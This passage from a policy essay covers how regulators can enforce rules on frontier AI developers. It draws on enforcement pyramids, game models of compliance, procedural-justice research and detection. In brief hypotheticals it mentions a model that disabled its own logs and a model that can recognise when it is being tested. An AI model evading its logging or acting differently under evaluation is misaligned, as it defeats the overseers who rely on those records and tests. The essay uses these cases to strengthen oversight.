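John Scholz, who with Robert Kagan described the three types of firm, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that companies feel any duty. He modeled enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a company and a regulator. In each round the company complies or cheats, and the regulator cooperates or punishes. The numbers below are the standard illustrative payoffs to the company in such a game.

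| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company cheats** | 5 | 1 |

For example, the company gets 0 if it openly reports a fault and the regulator uses the report to prosecute it. The regulator has the same payoffs in reverse. It does best, with 5, if it is strict with a company that is making an honest effort, and worst, with 0, if it trusts a company that cheats.

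In a single round, the company cheats and the regulator punishes, so each gets 1 instead of 3, as in the earlier game between two developers. Repeating the game can change this if the regulator uses tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates in the first round and then copies the company's last move, so it punishes a company that has just cheated and forgives one that has returned to compliance.

Suppose the company cheats once and then complies again. It gets 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, when the regulator retaliates, and after that it gets 3 as before. If it had complied throughout, it would have had 3 in each of those two rounds. Let *w* be what one unit of payoff in the next round is worth to the company today. Complying is at least as good as cheating once when

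3 + 3*w* ≥ 5 + 0 × *w*, which means *w* ≥ 2/3

A company that cheats in every round gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Complying does at least as well when *w* is at least 1/2, so a company patient enough not to cheat once will not cheat in every round either. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat therefore works only if the next round is worth at least two-thirds as much to the company as the present one.

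The value of *w* depends on how much the company prefers money now to money later, and on how likely it thinks another round is. If a round lasts a year and the company can earn 20 per cent a year on its money, a payoff next year is worth about 0.83 of the same payoff today, which is above the two-thirds needed for compliance to pay. But if the company sees only a 70 per cent chance that the regulator will still be able to punish it next year, *w* falls to 0.58 and cheating pays. That chance has to be at least 80 per cent to keep *w* at two-thirds or above.

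A developer that expects a decisive lead soon may not meet this condition. If its leaders think the first company to automate AI research will pull so far ahead that neither rivals nor regulators can do much about it, they would see the current round as possibly the last one that matters. Tit-for-tat would then fail even if they were wrong, because it depends on what they believe. A developer that expects to run out of money within a year may be just as hard to deter.

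The prospect of a decisive lead also makes cheating more valuable. If cheating alone brings 8 instead of 5, the company complies only when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 8, so *w* must be at least 5/3. But *w* cannot exceed 1, because nobody values the next round more than the present one, so in this case a single round of ordinary retaliation cannot deter even the most patient company.

A regulator can respond by acting faster. Suppose it retaliates within three months instead of a year, and the gains and losses in each round shrink in proportion. The company then complies if it sees at least a 70 per cent chance that the regulator will still matter in three months. If that chance stays the same every quarter, the company needs to see only about a 24 per cent chance that the regulator will still matter in a year, compared with 80 per cent when the regulator takes a year to act.

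Harsher retaliation also helps. If each punishment takes another 3 from the company, its payoffs of 1 and 0 become −2 and −3, and the required *w* drops from two-thirds to one-third. A pyramid has this advantage over simple tit-for-tat, which has only one punishment.

Both sides must also be able to tell what the other has done. Suppose the regulator wrongly thinks a company has cheated and punishes it. If the company also plays tit-for-tat, it retaliates by cheating in the next round, while the regulator goes back to cooperating. They then take turns punishing each other, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Such mistakes are likely when nobody is sure what a competent AI evaluation looks like. The regulator should therefore ask the company for an explanation before punishing it, even if the company's managers care only about money.

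### What happened when regulators escalated

Many agencies that say they use a pyramid may not do so in a way that companies notice. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian businesses how the competition regulator had reacted to them during its investigations, and how they had reacted in turn. They found little evidence of tit-for-tat. Where it occurred, they found slight evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. A more conciliatory style, based on repairing harm and relationships, was associated with better attitudes but not better behaviour.

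In related work on the same regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes and managed their compliance better, though only a minority saw it that way. These results rely on firms' own accounts of the regulator, and firms that were already behaving well may have been treated more gently and remembered it more favorably. Still, the results suggest that when the theory has failed, the cause has more often been how regulators applied it than a flaw in its reasoning.

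The Australian Taxation Office adopted a pyramid in 1998, when it was worried about the cash economy and aggressive tax planning and needed public cooperation with a new sales tax. Its Compliance Model starts with education and discussion and moves through enquiries and audits to prosecution and prison. According to Valerie Braithwaite, officers consider both how serious an offence is and whether the taxpayer is self-critical and willing to make amends. Tax authorities in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor-Leste and Pennsylvania have adapted the model.

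Putting the pyramid into practice was harder. Officers visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check their registration details and build a good relationship. The officers did not know whether they should also look for signs of tax evasion. The dealers did not believe the official reason, since the government already had their details. When the tax office then acted on suspicions from these visits, it undermined the trust the visits were meant to create. An AI regulator that invites engineers to an informal conversation should first decide whether it may use what they say in a case against their employer, and tell them.

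The office's work on transfer pricing resembles AI regulation more closely. Transfer prices are what companies in the same multinational group charge one another, and a group can cut its tax bill by setting them so that profits appear in low-tax countries. As with assessing a model's risks, the right answer is debatable, and the company has expert advisers and most of the information. Officials adopted a pyramid in this field, which is evidence that they found it workable, but not that escalation made multinationals pay more tax.

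In *Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement*, Christian (2017) reports a more impressive result for American businesses that had stolen or evaded sales tax. Officials worked closely with them and postponed harsher measures as long as the businesses cooperated. This approach produced $322.19 in tax assessments for every dollar it cost, compared with $5.21 under enforcement that relied on deterrence alone.

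A difference of more than sixty times is too large to take at face value. The study was not a randomised experiment, so the businesses that received the new treatment may have owed more tax or been easier to assess than the others. An assessment is also only a demand for tax, which the business may not pay. The study is reasonable evidence that cooperation backed by a threat can be cheap, but it doesn't justify expecting a similar return from AI developers.

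The strongest evidence for raising penalties in steps comes from air pollution enforcement. The EPA labels the worst offenders "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily. A draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2019) describes a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The next year, the refinery was fined twice as much for a minor release as it had been for similar ones earlier. Penalties stayed high until it had made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal treatment.

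*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) used records from 2007 to 2013 on almost all US plants in heavily polluting industries. It estimated, from when plants chose to invest in cleaner equipment, how costly they found investment, inspections, fines and being labelled a high-priority violator. It then simulated fining every violator the same amount whatever its record. In the published version, damage from pollution would rise by 164 per cent if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage at its actual level, regulators would have to impose more than six times as much in fines.

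Escalation saves money in this model because most plants fix their problems before they reach the expensive stage. The draft also estimated that carrying the label was as costly to a plant as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, perhaps because it damaged the plant's reputation with the local community. Making fines rise even more steeply would have achieved little more.

These figures come from a simulation and depend heavily on how the researchers built it; the draft had put the rise in damage at 267 per cent. The agency also based escalation on a plant's record, not on how cooperative its managers were. Regulatory Frontlines points out that not every scheme that escalates is responsive regulation. The study is therefore good evidence for treating repeat offenders more severely, but it does not test whether officials should begin with persuasion.

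*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. Laws and punishments used alone had no significant deterrent effect on companies. Regulatory policy, such as regular inspections, had a significant effect in some types of study but not others. Only combinations of measures worked consistently, and they worked on both companies and individuals.

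John Braithwaite lists this review among the evidence that responsive regulation is effective. It supports using several tools together, but not necessarily escalating from one to the next, because a study can count as a combination if, for instance, an agency inspects and fines at the same time. "Corporate crime" is also a broad category, and critics have questioned whether studies of such different offences belong in one average. Schell-Busey and colleagues themselves asked researchers to define the term more clearly and consistently.

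Regulatory Frontlines reviewed 30 articles that directly assessed responsive regulation. Across the 24 cases they covered, the approach did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the outcome depended on how officials carried it out. Half of the favourable cases included no measurement of the improvement. The approach seemed to work best where regulators and firms met repeatedly and firms took a long view, which is consistent with the game and the Dutch experiment. Frontier developers meet their regulators repeatedly, but it is far from clear that they take a long view.

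### Objections to the pyramid

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, see the pyramid as a considerable advance on relying only on punishment or only on persuasion, but they raise several objections to it. One is that companies break rules for different reasons, and often respond more to competition or to the habits of their industry than to anything a regulator does. If officials already know that a group of firms ignores advice, starting with advice wastes time.

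John Braithwaite could reply that officials seldom know in advance which companies will cooperate, and that a company's response to a mild request helps them find out. That is a good reply when asking first does little harm. It is weaker for frontier developers, because their regulator can learn a lot about each of them before anything goes wrong. The regulator should use this knowledge and not start as gently with a company that deceived it last year as with one that has always been open.

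Baldwin and Black also observe that several regulators often share the same field. The AI Office and the authorities in California, New York and Illinois could all deal with one developer over the same model. Suppose the developer tells California about a fault and California responds with advice, but New York then uses the same disclosure to seek a penalty. The developer has cooperated and received the payoff of 0, so it will probably tell both states less next time. The regulators could agree on which of them leads on a particular problem, but they could not promise that the others would never act, since each has its own law to enforce.

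Moving down the pyramid can be harder than moving up. A company that has spent two years fighting a fine in court may not want to return to informal discussions afterwards. Baldwin and Black also note that a constant threat of severe punishment can make genuinely voluntary compliance impossible. The Texas refinery regained its normal status after investing in better equipment. A developer is more likely to cooperate after a penalty if the regulator has told it in advance what it must do to regain ordinary treatment.

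Christine Parker, an Australian law professor, identified a political problem she called the compliance trap. A regulator cannot appeal to a company's conscience if business leaders and politicians do not regard the violation as seriously wrong. If the regulator punishes the company anyway, businesses may complain of unfairness and politicians may weaken the regulator. If it avoids the conflict, companies learn that the rule does not matter much. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes the related hypothesis that tit-for-tat works only where regulators can narrow the gap between the law and the moral views of the people they regulate.

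AI developers accept that a catastrophe would be terrible, so a regulator can appeal to their conscience when it requires them to test whether a model could help with biological weapons. This will be much harder with a filing requirement that engineers consider useless. Because of the trap, the regulator has reason to explain what each rule prevents, and to save the severe steps for rules whose purpose most people in the industry accept.

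Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that academics and officials reduced a broad theory to one diagram. Officials liked the pyramid because it justified their professional discretion, even though gradual escalation proved difficult in practice. Researchers neglected larger questions about how a society should regulate a capitalist economy. John Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, agrees that listening flexibly is more fundamental than the pyramid. He also insists that a third party take part, because money will otherwise capture and corrupt the relationship between regulator and business.

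That danger is serious when the same few officials and companies deal with each other for years. Private persuasion leaves little trace, so outsiders cannot tell whether an official who took no action was being patient or had been won over. A regulator could let independent auditors or public-interest groups see a record of its warnings and what the companies did about them.

### When the first violation may be the last

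The most important objection for frontier AI is that a tit-for-tat regulator retaliates only after a company has cheated, and with a dangerous model the first violation could cause a catastrophe. Baldwin and Black accept that a regulator may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid in such cases.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an untested model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and that this risk recurs every month the model is in use. Each month of persuasion then has an expected cost of $1 billion, while holding the model back would cost the company about $0.42 billion a month in revenue, so stopping first is better. On these figures, persuasion is cheaper only if the monthly risk is below about 1 in 24,000.

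Officials will often be unsure whether there is a problem. If they think there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the company skipped the test, a month's delay has an expected cost of $100 million, and asking questions before stopping anything is cheaper than stopping it immediately. The result depends entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well, but the calculation shows why a regulator should find out quickly whether a suspicion is true. Asking costs far less if the company must answer within two days than if it has two months.

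John Braithwaite describes starting with persuasion as a presumption, so his theory allows exceptions. The main argument for persuasion is mostly an argument against blaming people too soon, and officials can stop an activity without blaming anyone. They could ask a developer to hold back a model for two weeks while both sides examine a test, and impose no fine if the company had made an honest mistake. The company would lose some revenue but keep its reputation. Whether a regulator could enforce such a request depends on its power to order a halt.

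### Where to start with an AI developer

Regulators can safely start mildly when waiting does little harm, the company can still put things right, and it may have misunderstood the rule. The table applies these conditions to possible violations of current laws.

| Violation | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late transparency report or summary of training content | Reminder | Officials can see the failure, and a short wait does little harm |
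| Honest disagreement about what counts as a state-of-the-art test, for a model no more capable than those already in use | Discussion | The standard is unclear, and both sides may learn something |
| Late report of an incident that is over and caused no injury | Warning with a short deadline for a full account | The company may have misread the rule, but officials need the facts |
| Deliberately false or incomplete statement about catastrophic risk | Penalty | The company already knows that it did wrong |
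| Dangerous-capability test skipped before the release of a more capable model | Halt first, then discussion | The harm may be irreversible |
| Serious weakness in the protection of a model's weights | Immediate repair, with a penalty for delay | Nobody can recall stolen weights once copies exist |

Deception needs a severe response even when the fault it hides is small. Every mild step depends on what the company says about itself, and officials who overlook a lie can no longer rely on its answers. Repeated violations also justify starting higher on the pyramid. A company that has filed its report late three times has already been reminded, and the evidence from air pollution suggests that treating it like a first offender would be expensive.

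Some violations will look minor at first and turn out to be serious. If a company submits its summary of internal risks late, the company may have been disorganised, or its staff may have been arguing about whether to disclose that a model had disabled its logs. An official can still begin with a phone call, but should ask what caused the delay and whether any assessment remains unfinished. If the company will not answer, the official should treat the delay as a sign of possible danger rather than as late paperwork.

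## Whether fair treatment by the regulator makes firms comply

Suppose a regulator fines two developers the same amount for skipping the same test. It shows the first developer the evidence, hears its engineers and explains why their answers did not change the decision. The second developer learns of its fine from a press release. Its managers will probably be angrier than the first developer's, and they may be less honest with the regulator next time. Many researchers think that such differences in treatment affect whether people obey the law.

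### What counts as fair treatment

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority decides and how it treats people, apart from the outcome. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, an overview written with a colleague, divides it into fair decision-making and fair personal treatment. Each has two elements:

- *Voice* means that people can give their side before the authority decides.
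- *Neutrality* means that officials decide on the facts and apply the same rules to everyone.
- *Respect* means that officials are courteous and take people's rights seriously.
- *Trust* means that people believe the officials' motives are good, for example that they want to prevent harm rather than win headlines.

Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, list six criteria from Tyler's earlier work. Two of them, accuracy and correctability, go beyond these elements. Accuracy means using the best available information, and correctability means that people can ask another authority to correct a mistake.

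Fair treatment is different from lenient treatment. A regulator can listen carefully to a company and still impose the maximum fine. Letting a favourite company off is lenient but unfair. A company can also win its case even though officials treated it badly.

Cooperation, in which the regulator and the company share information and solve problems together, is also different from fairness, because it could be unfair to the company's rivals. In the Dutch experiment on financial firms, supportive letters led to worse reports than strict ones. That is evidence against sounding friendly, but it is little evidence about fairness, because a strict letter can be just as fair as a supportive one.

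### How fairness is supposed to work

In Tyler's theory, fair treatment makes an authority more legitimate, meaning that people believe it deserves to make decisions that bind them. This belief makes them feel obliged to obey, even when they are unlikely to be caught. According to Rorie and colleagues, being heard also shows people that they are valued members of a group, which makes them more inclined to follow its rules.

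This would be very useful to a regulator that cannot see most of what a developer does. If managers at the company whose model disables its logs thought the AI Office was legitimate, they might report the fault even though officials would probably never find it.

But fair treatment might not make firms comply. Managers may think an official is fair and still doubt that the government should regulate AI at all. They may also accept the regulator's authority and break a rule anyway, because an early release is worth so much.

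Surveys often show that people who feel fairly treated are more willing to obey. But people who already obey may have been treated better, or may remember their treatment more favourably. The same may be true of the businesses that described their dealings with Australia's competition regulator.

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised this problem in a 2017 review of research on criminal justice, most of it about the police. In a later update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, they considered several new studies and still saw a lack of evidence that policies to make treatment fairer cause people to comply. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* similarly argues that three decades of research have convincingly linked perceived fairness to legitimacy but provided little evidence that efforts to police more fairly substantially improve cooperation.

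Experiments give some support to the first step, from fair treatment to legitimacy. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a thesis that draws on a randomised trial of Scottish policing and several online experiments, concludes that fair treatment affects how legitimate people consider the police. It attributes the effect to people's sense of personal power rather than their social identity, which counts against the idea that fairness works by making people feel they belong. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* looked at whether views of fairness or legitimacy changed first among young offenders, and found it unclear whether fair policing makes them see the police as more legitimate.

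There is less experimental evidence that fairness changes what people do. Rorie and colleagues cite a randomised study of police traffic stops in Queensland, Australia, in which fair procedures promoted compliance. But a driver stopped by police decides alone whether to obey, whereas many people share the decision to release an AI model.

### Taxpayers who doubt the law

Kristina Murphy worked with Valerie Braithwaite on the study of Australians whom the tax office had pursued for joining mass-marketed avoidance schemes. In *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, Murphy (2016) examined whether fair treatment could win over people who resisted an authority or dismissed it altogether, two of Braithwaite's motivational postures. Using surveys of tax offenders, followed over time, and of people who had recently dealt with the police, she concluded that fair treatment could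 promote compliance.

Following the same people over time makes it easier to tell whether fair treatment came before the change in behaviour. But Murphy relied on what people said about their own compliance. Someone who has come to like the tax office may want to seem more honest than they are, and a tax offender has a reason not to admit to a new offence. The surveys are better evidence about attitudes than about how much tax people paid.

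Most earlier studies had measured only whether people accepted the authority, not whether they accepted the laws it enforced. Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, measured the two separately in surveys on taxation, social security and law enforcement. In all three, fair treatment mattered more for compliance among people who doubted the law than among those who accepted it.

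If the same is true of AI developers, a regulator would gain most from listening carefully when it enforces a rule that engineers think is pointless. Engineers who already believe in testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons will probably run the test however the regulator treats them.

Valerie Braithwaite observes that reasonable and respectful treatment helps to open a conversation, but that responsive regulation also has to include debate about what the law is for. If a developer objects that a required test is uninformative because the model can recognise it, courtesy would not be enough, and officials would have to show that the company is wrong or accept a better test.

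### Nursing homes that inspectors visited twice

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) was the first statistical test of the theory on organisations. It examined Australian nursing homes after the national government took over inspections in 1987. A team of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours at each home and rated it on 31 standards in areas such as health care, privacy and safety. The team then discussed its first ratings with the staff and sometimes came back for more information. The home had six weeks to object to the final report.

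Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly after 18 to 20 months. After the second visit, the researchers sent a questionnaire to directors who still ran the same home. They asked whether inspectors were consistent and unbiased, respected the director's rights and listened, and whether a home could get a mistake corrected. They could then check whether homes whose directors thought the process was fair had met more standards at the second visit.

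Perceived fairness did not clearly predict how much homes improved. Each extra point of perceived fairness, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with an improvement of only 0.15 of a standard, which was smaller than the margin of error and so could have been due to chance. Fear of sanctions did not predict improvement either, but homes improved more if their inspectors reported using a lot of praise.

Fairness correlated much more strongly with directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme, at 0.54, but the correlation between satisfaction and the home's latest ratings was only 0.15. Among the Australian businesses that dealt with the competition regulator, a conciliatory style was likewise associated with better attitudes but not with better behaviour. A regulator that surveys companies and finds them satisfied should not conclude that they are complying.

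When Makkai and Braithwaite examined each part of fairness separately, directors' sense of control over the process did predict improvement in their homes. This meant feeling that inspectors gave them a chance to speak, took notice of what they said and let it influence the ratings. The researchers had expected this result after watching 58 inspections, so it is less likely to be due to chance. It also fits the finding from the policing experiments that fair treatment works through a sense of personal power.

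But directors answered these questions after they had received their second set of ratings. A director whose ratings had just gone up may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. Directors who argued well may also have talked the inspectors into higher ratings without improving the home. Makkai and Braithwaite think this unlikely, because independent inspectors who rated the same 50 homes agreed very closely. They wanted experiments to settle whether directors' views of the inspectors or the higher ratings came first.

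John Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, reported from the same inspections that homes improved more when inspectors trusted them. Again, the cause could run the other way, since inspectors trusted homes less if they were at risk of giving poor care. A regulator that trusted every developer equally could not expect the same result.

### Chemical plants and their discharges

Research on American chemical plants comes closer to measuring real compliance. Earnhart and Glicksman surveyed plants with permits to discharge wastewater for *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement* (2015). They scored each plant's relationship with its regulator from 0 to 7, giving one point for each sign of cooperation, such as usually dealing with the same official, never having asked a politician for help, and describing its treatment as "always fair".

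Across the 215 plants analysed, each extra point was associated with about 24 per cent more self-audits (a plant's own checks on whether it meets the rules) per year. Well-run plants may both audit more and get on better with officials, but the researchers tested for this statistically and found no sign that it explained the result.

Fairness was only one of the seven points. About 97 per cent of plants called their relationship with the regulator generally cooperative, but only 81 per cent said they were always treated fairly, and the correlation between these answers was a modest 0.35. *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement* (2015), a second paper by the same researchers, examined the points separately. Plants conducted audits more often if the relationship was stable and of high quality, but less often if they considered it completely fair.

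Earnhart, Harrington and Glicksman (2021) compared how fair enforcement was seen to be at each plant with how well the plant kept to its discharge limits. In most circumstances, plants complied less well where enforcement was seen as fairer. Perceived fairness made federal inspections and informal enforcement more effective, but it made state inspections and formal orders without a penalty less effective.

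One explanation is that managers call a regulator fair when it asks little of them, in which case the survey partly measured leniency. Another is that managers keep discharges well below the limit because they fear harsh punishment for an accident, and may allow a smaller margin if they expect officials to be reasonable. On average, the plants discharged only about a quarter of what their permits allowed, so most of the difference in compliance was probably in how far below the limit they stayed.

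These results make it difficult to claim that companies will pollute less simply because they think the regulator is fair. They do not justify treating companies unfairly, though, because the researchers did not assign plants to fair and unfair officials at random, and the mixed pattern across types of enforcement is hard to explain with any single theory. Support for the fairness theory is strongest in studies that rely on what people say about themselves, and weaker in those that use inspection ratings or pollution records.

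### Who inside a company notices

A nursing home director ran a small organisation and dealt with inspectors in person. At a frontier developer, lawyers would probably read the regulator's letters, safety staff would answer its technical questions, and senior executives would decide when to release the model. Those executives might therefore not notice how fairly an official had treated the lawyers.

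Rorie and colleagues tested how much managers' beliefs about fair procedures affect their decisions about whether to break environmental law. In 2008 and 2009, they invited several thousand American professionals with environmental responsibilities to take an online survey, and about 12 per cent of them, 717 people, responded. Each person read short stories about a manager who broke the law, for example by discharging too much of a toxic substance, or who did more than the law required. The researchers randomly varied details of the stories and asked how likely the respondent was to act as the manager did.

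In a study by Rorie and colleagues, respondents admitted at least a 10 per cent chance of breaking the law in 38 per cent of the cases. Their beliefs about fair procedures and legitimacy predicted very little. Some of these beliefs were associated with less willingness to ignore an agency's order, or more willingness to improve security around toxic chemicals, but none predicted whether someone would discharge toxins or mislabel hazardous waste. The researchers suggest that fairness matters only where managers deal directly with officials.

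Respondents said what they thought regulators ought to do, not how regulators had treated them, so the survey tests the theory only indirectly. It is more informative about power within companies. Respondents were generally more willing to break the law, or to do more than it required, when a supervisor had asked them to. An AI engineer who respects the regulator may still cut a test short if the head of the project asks.

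A regulator can try to reach the person who makes the decision. If it plans to object to a release date, it could ask the executive who set the date to attend the meeting, along with the company's lawyers. The executive would then hear the reasons directly and could answer them. Safety staff should attend too, because they may know that the executive's account of a test is incomplete, although they may not feel free to say so in front of their employer.

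A fine that seems unfair can also lead a company to harm the people the rules are meant to protect. The head of an American nursing home association told the researchers that if an administrator thought a fine was unfair, "he'll spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". Patients would get worse food, and the administrator would blame the officials. At an AI developer, an executive who resented a penalty could take the money from the safety team's budget. The regulator could prevent some of this by checking what happened to safety work after the fine.

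### Equal treatment, reasons and appeals

There are so few frontier developers that each will notice how the regulator treats the others. If one developer has to delay a release to run a test that a rival skipped without consequences, its managers will probably think the regulator is unfair.

Equal treatment also matters to a company that cares only about money. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a moderate penalty worked only if each expected the other to obey, and a regulator known to favour one company undermines that expectation. According to research cited by Rorie and colleagues, punishing offenders reassures other firms in an industry that deceit does not bring an advantage.

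Officials need to be consistent in ways that companies can see. Independent inspectors gave Australian nursing homes almost the same ratings, yet 35 per cent of directors disagreed that inspection teams were consistent. An AI regulator could publish the questions it asks every developer before a major release and explain any exceptions. It could still examine a company more closely for having lied to it, as long as it would treat any other company that lied the same way.

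Private cooperation can make a regulator look biased even when it is not. In November 2026, Amodei proposed new laws for frontier developers. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, for example by adopting rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. The accusation is not evidence of capture, but if a smaller developer believes it, the regulator will struggle to convince that developer that a costly test is for public safety.

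Officials can reduce this suspicion by letting every developer comment on a proposed test, and by publishing which companies asked for changes and why officials accepted or refused each request. They would have to leave out details that could help someone misuse a model.

A decision should also answer the company's arguments. In Valerie Braithwaite's account of responsive regulation, officials fully explain their disapproval and attend to opposing arguments. She warns that officials who apply rules mechanically may be consistent and impartial but still seem ill informed and unreasonable to the people they regulate. If a developer has used a different test because it thinks the one in the Code of Practice is uninformative, a reply that only quotes the Code will give the same impression.

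Hearing a company before deciding can also prevent mistakes. Nursing home directors agreed with inspectors on an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, so they could focus on the few disputed ratings when they talked after the visit. AI regulators will probably make more mistakes than these inspectors did, so they have good reason to listen even if fair treatment doesn't affect a company's willingness to comply.

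Appeals are the safeguard against any remaining mistakes. The nursing home study offers little evidence of their effect, because directors hardly ever used them and about half had no opinion on whether they worked. An inspector in New Jersey explained why homes seldom challenged a ban on admitting new patients: "As soon as you fix this, it's lifted." A developer would have less reason to go to court if it knew a restriction would end once it completed a particular test.

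Developers will still appeal against large fines, and fair procedure helps a regulator defend those fines, because a court is more likely to cancel a decision if officials ignored the company's evidence. A long appeal does little harm if the dispute is about money, but it could be dangerous if the company keeps using an untested model until the court decides. In such cases, the regulator could keep the model on hold and have officials who had no part in the original decision review that decision within days.

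### When obeying costs a company its lead

The deterrence formula can show how much fairness would have to achieve. Let *L* be the amount of profit that a company's leaders would give up in order to obey a regulator they consider legitimate. The company then complies when

*p* × *F* + *L* ≥ *G*

As before, *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the fine and *G* the gain, which was $420 million for a model released a month early. If *p* is 0.5 and fair treatment raises *L*, the value of legitimacy, from zero to $50 million, the necessary fine falls from $840 million to $740 million, which is still very large.

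The same goodwill would be more than enough to make a firm comply with a cheap duty. If a transparency report costs $200,000 to write, a company whose leaders would give up $1 million to obey will publish it without any threat. Fair treatment should therefore improve compliance most for reports, answers to questions and early warnings of faults, where a company loses little by being honest, and least for a test that would let a rival release its model first.

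Nobody has measured *L* for an AI developer, and it could be negative. If a company's leaders think a regulator has singled them out, they may spend money fighting a rule that would have been cheaper to obey. When the company's lead is at stake, preventing such a fight may be the most a regulator can expect from treating it fairly.

Fairness could also affect *p*, the chance that the developer is fined. Suppose a developer faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion and thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of paying it. The expected fine is $375 million, less than the $420 million it would gain by skipping required tests. If employees trust the regulator enough to report skipped tests, and this raises the chance to 30 per cent, the expected fine becomes $450 million, which exceeds the gain. In this example, the five-point increase adds $75 million to the expected fine, so it deters the violation more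 than $50 million of goodwill among the company's leaders would.

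## Finding violations and telling real compliance from paperwork

A regulator can warn, fine or criticise a developer only after someone notices that it broke a rule. If officials discover one skipped test in ten, the chance of punishment, *p*, cannot exceed 10 per cent, even if they win every case.

Persuasion depends on detection too. In the repeated game between a company and a regulator, tit-for-tat worked because the regulator always saw what the company had done. Suppose instead that it notices cheating with probability *d*. A company that cheats once gets 5 now. In the next round it gets 0 if the regulator noticed and 3 if it did not. Complying is at least as good when

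3 + 3*w* ≥ 5 + 3*w*(1 − *d*), which means *w* × *d* ≥ 2/3

Even a company that values the next round as much as this one (*w* = 1) will therefore cheat unless the regulator notices at least two-thirds of violations. If *w* is 0.83, the regulator has to notice about four-fifths. Harsher retaliation lowers these thresholds, but no punishment works if the regulator never notices violations (*d* = 0).

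### How paperwork replaces compliance

Because officials reward visible signs of compliance, companies produce them. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies. Edelman called these structures symbolic because they displayed attention to the law whether or not the employer changed whom it hired and promoted. She later argued that judges came to treat the structures as evidence of fair treatment, so employers helped define what the law required of them.

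American courts and agencies were more lenient towards companies that had internal compliance programmes. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec (2003) saw little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct, and thought they might serve largely to make companies look respectable and lower their liability.

Symbolic compliance can happen in good faith. An employer may believe in its new office, and the people who run it may push for real change. The risk is greatest where a rule is vague, such as the EU requirement that developers evaluate models by "state of the art" methods. If the AI Office accepted a long safety plan with several review committees as proof of good testing, developers would soon write long plans and appoint committees.

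A safeguard can also exist on paper but not run in practice. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in its August 2026 risk report. A description of the classifiers alone would have given an official no reason to suspect a gap, but the official would probably have found it quickly by asking for the classifiers' records on a random sample of all chats.

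### Facts that come from someone else

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds report most people's income directly to the tax authority, but only the taxpayer reports some other income, such as self-employment earnings. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the authority, which thoroughly audited half of a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The auditors found that people had failed to declare only about 0.3 per cent of the income that third parties reported, but about 40 per cent of the income that no third party reported.

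Differences in honesty cannot easily explain this gap. Having income that nobody else reported predicted evasion much better than age, sex or other social characteristics did. The audits may also have missed cash payments that left no record, in which case the true gap is larger. Most Danes seem to declare their wages because they know the tax authority already has the figure.

Some facts about frontier developers could come from third parties in the same way.

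| Fact | Who else may know it | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Cloud and chip suppliers | What the developer trained and how it tested the model |
| Failures of a released model | Business customers | Failures elsewhere, and what caused them |
| Whether a model could help with an attack | Outside evaluators | Anything that their level of access hides |
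| When staff began using an unreleased model | Almost nobody outside the company | How staff use it |

Suppose a developer tells California that its new model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, just under the law's threshold, but its cloud supplier's records show enough computing time for 2 × 10²⁶. Officials could then ask the developer to account for the difference. The mismatch alone would not prove that the developer lied, because it may have used the rest of the computing time for experiments.

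Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with funding from Microsoft, that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, and that users don't know the weaknesses. Commercial secrecy keeps the two groups from sharing what they know. A regulator that collected reports from both could notice a risk that neither had recognised.

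The Danish system also works because an employer usually gains little by helping an employee to lie. Some of the largest cloud suppliers own shares in AI developers, so they may have more to gain from helping a developer to mislead officials. A developer with its own data centres may need no cloud supplier at all. Third-party reports are most useful for facts that someone can count. A developer's risk assessment is more like income that only the taxpayer reports, so officials need someone to examine whether it was done properly.

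### Who chooses and pays the auditor

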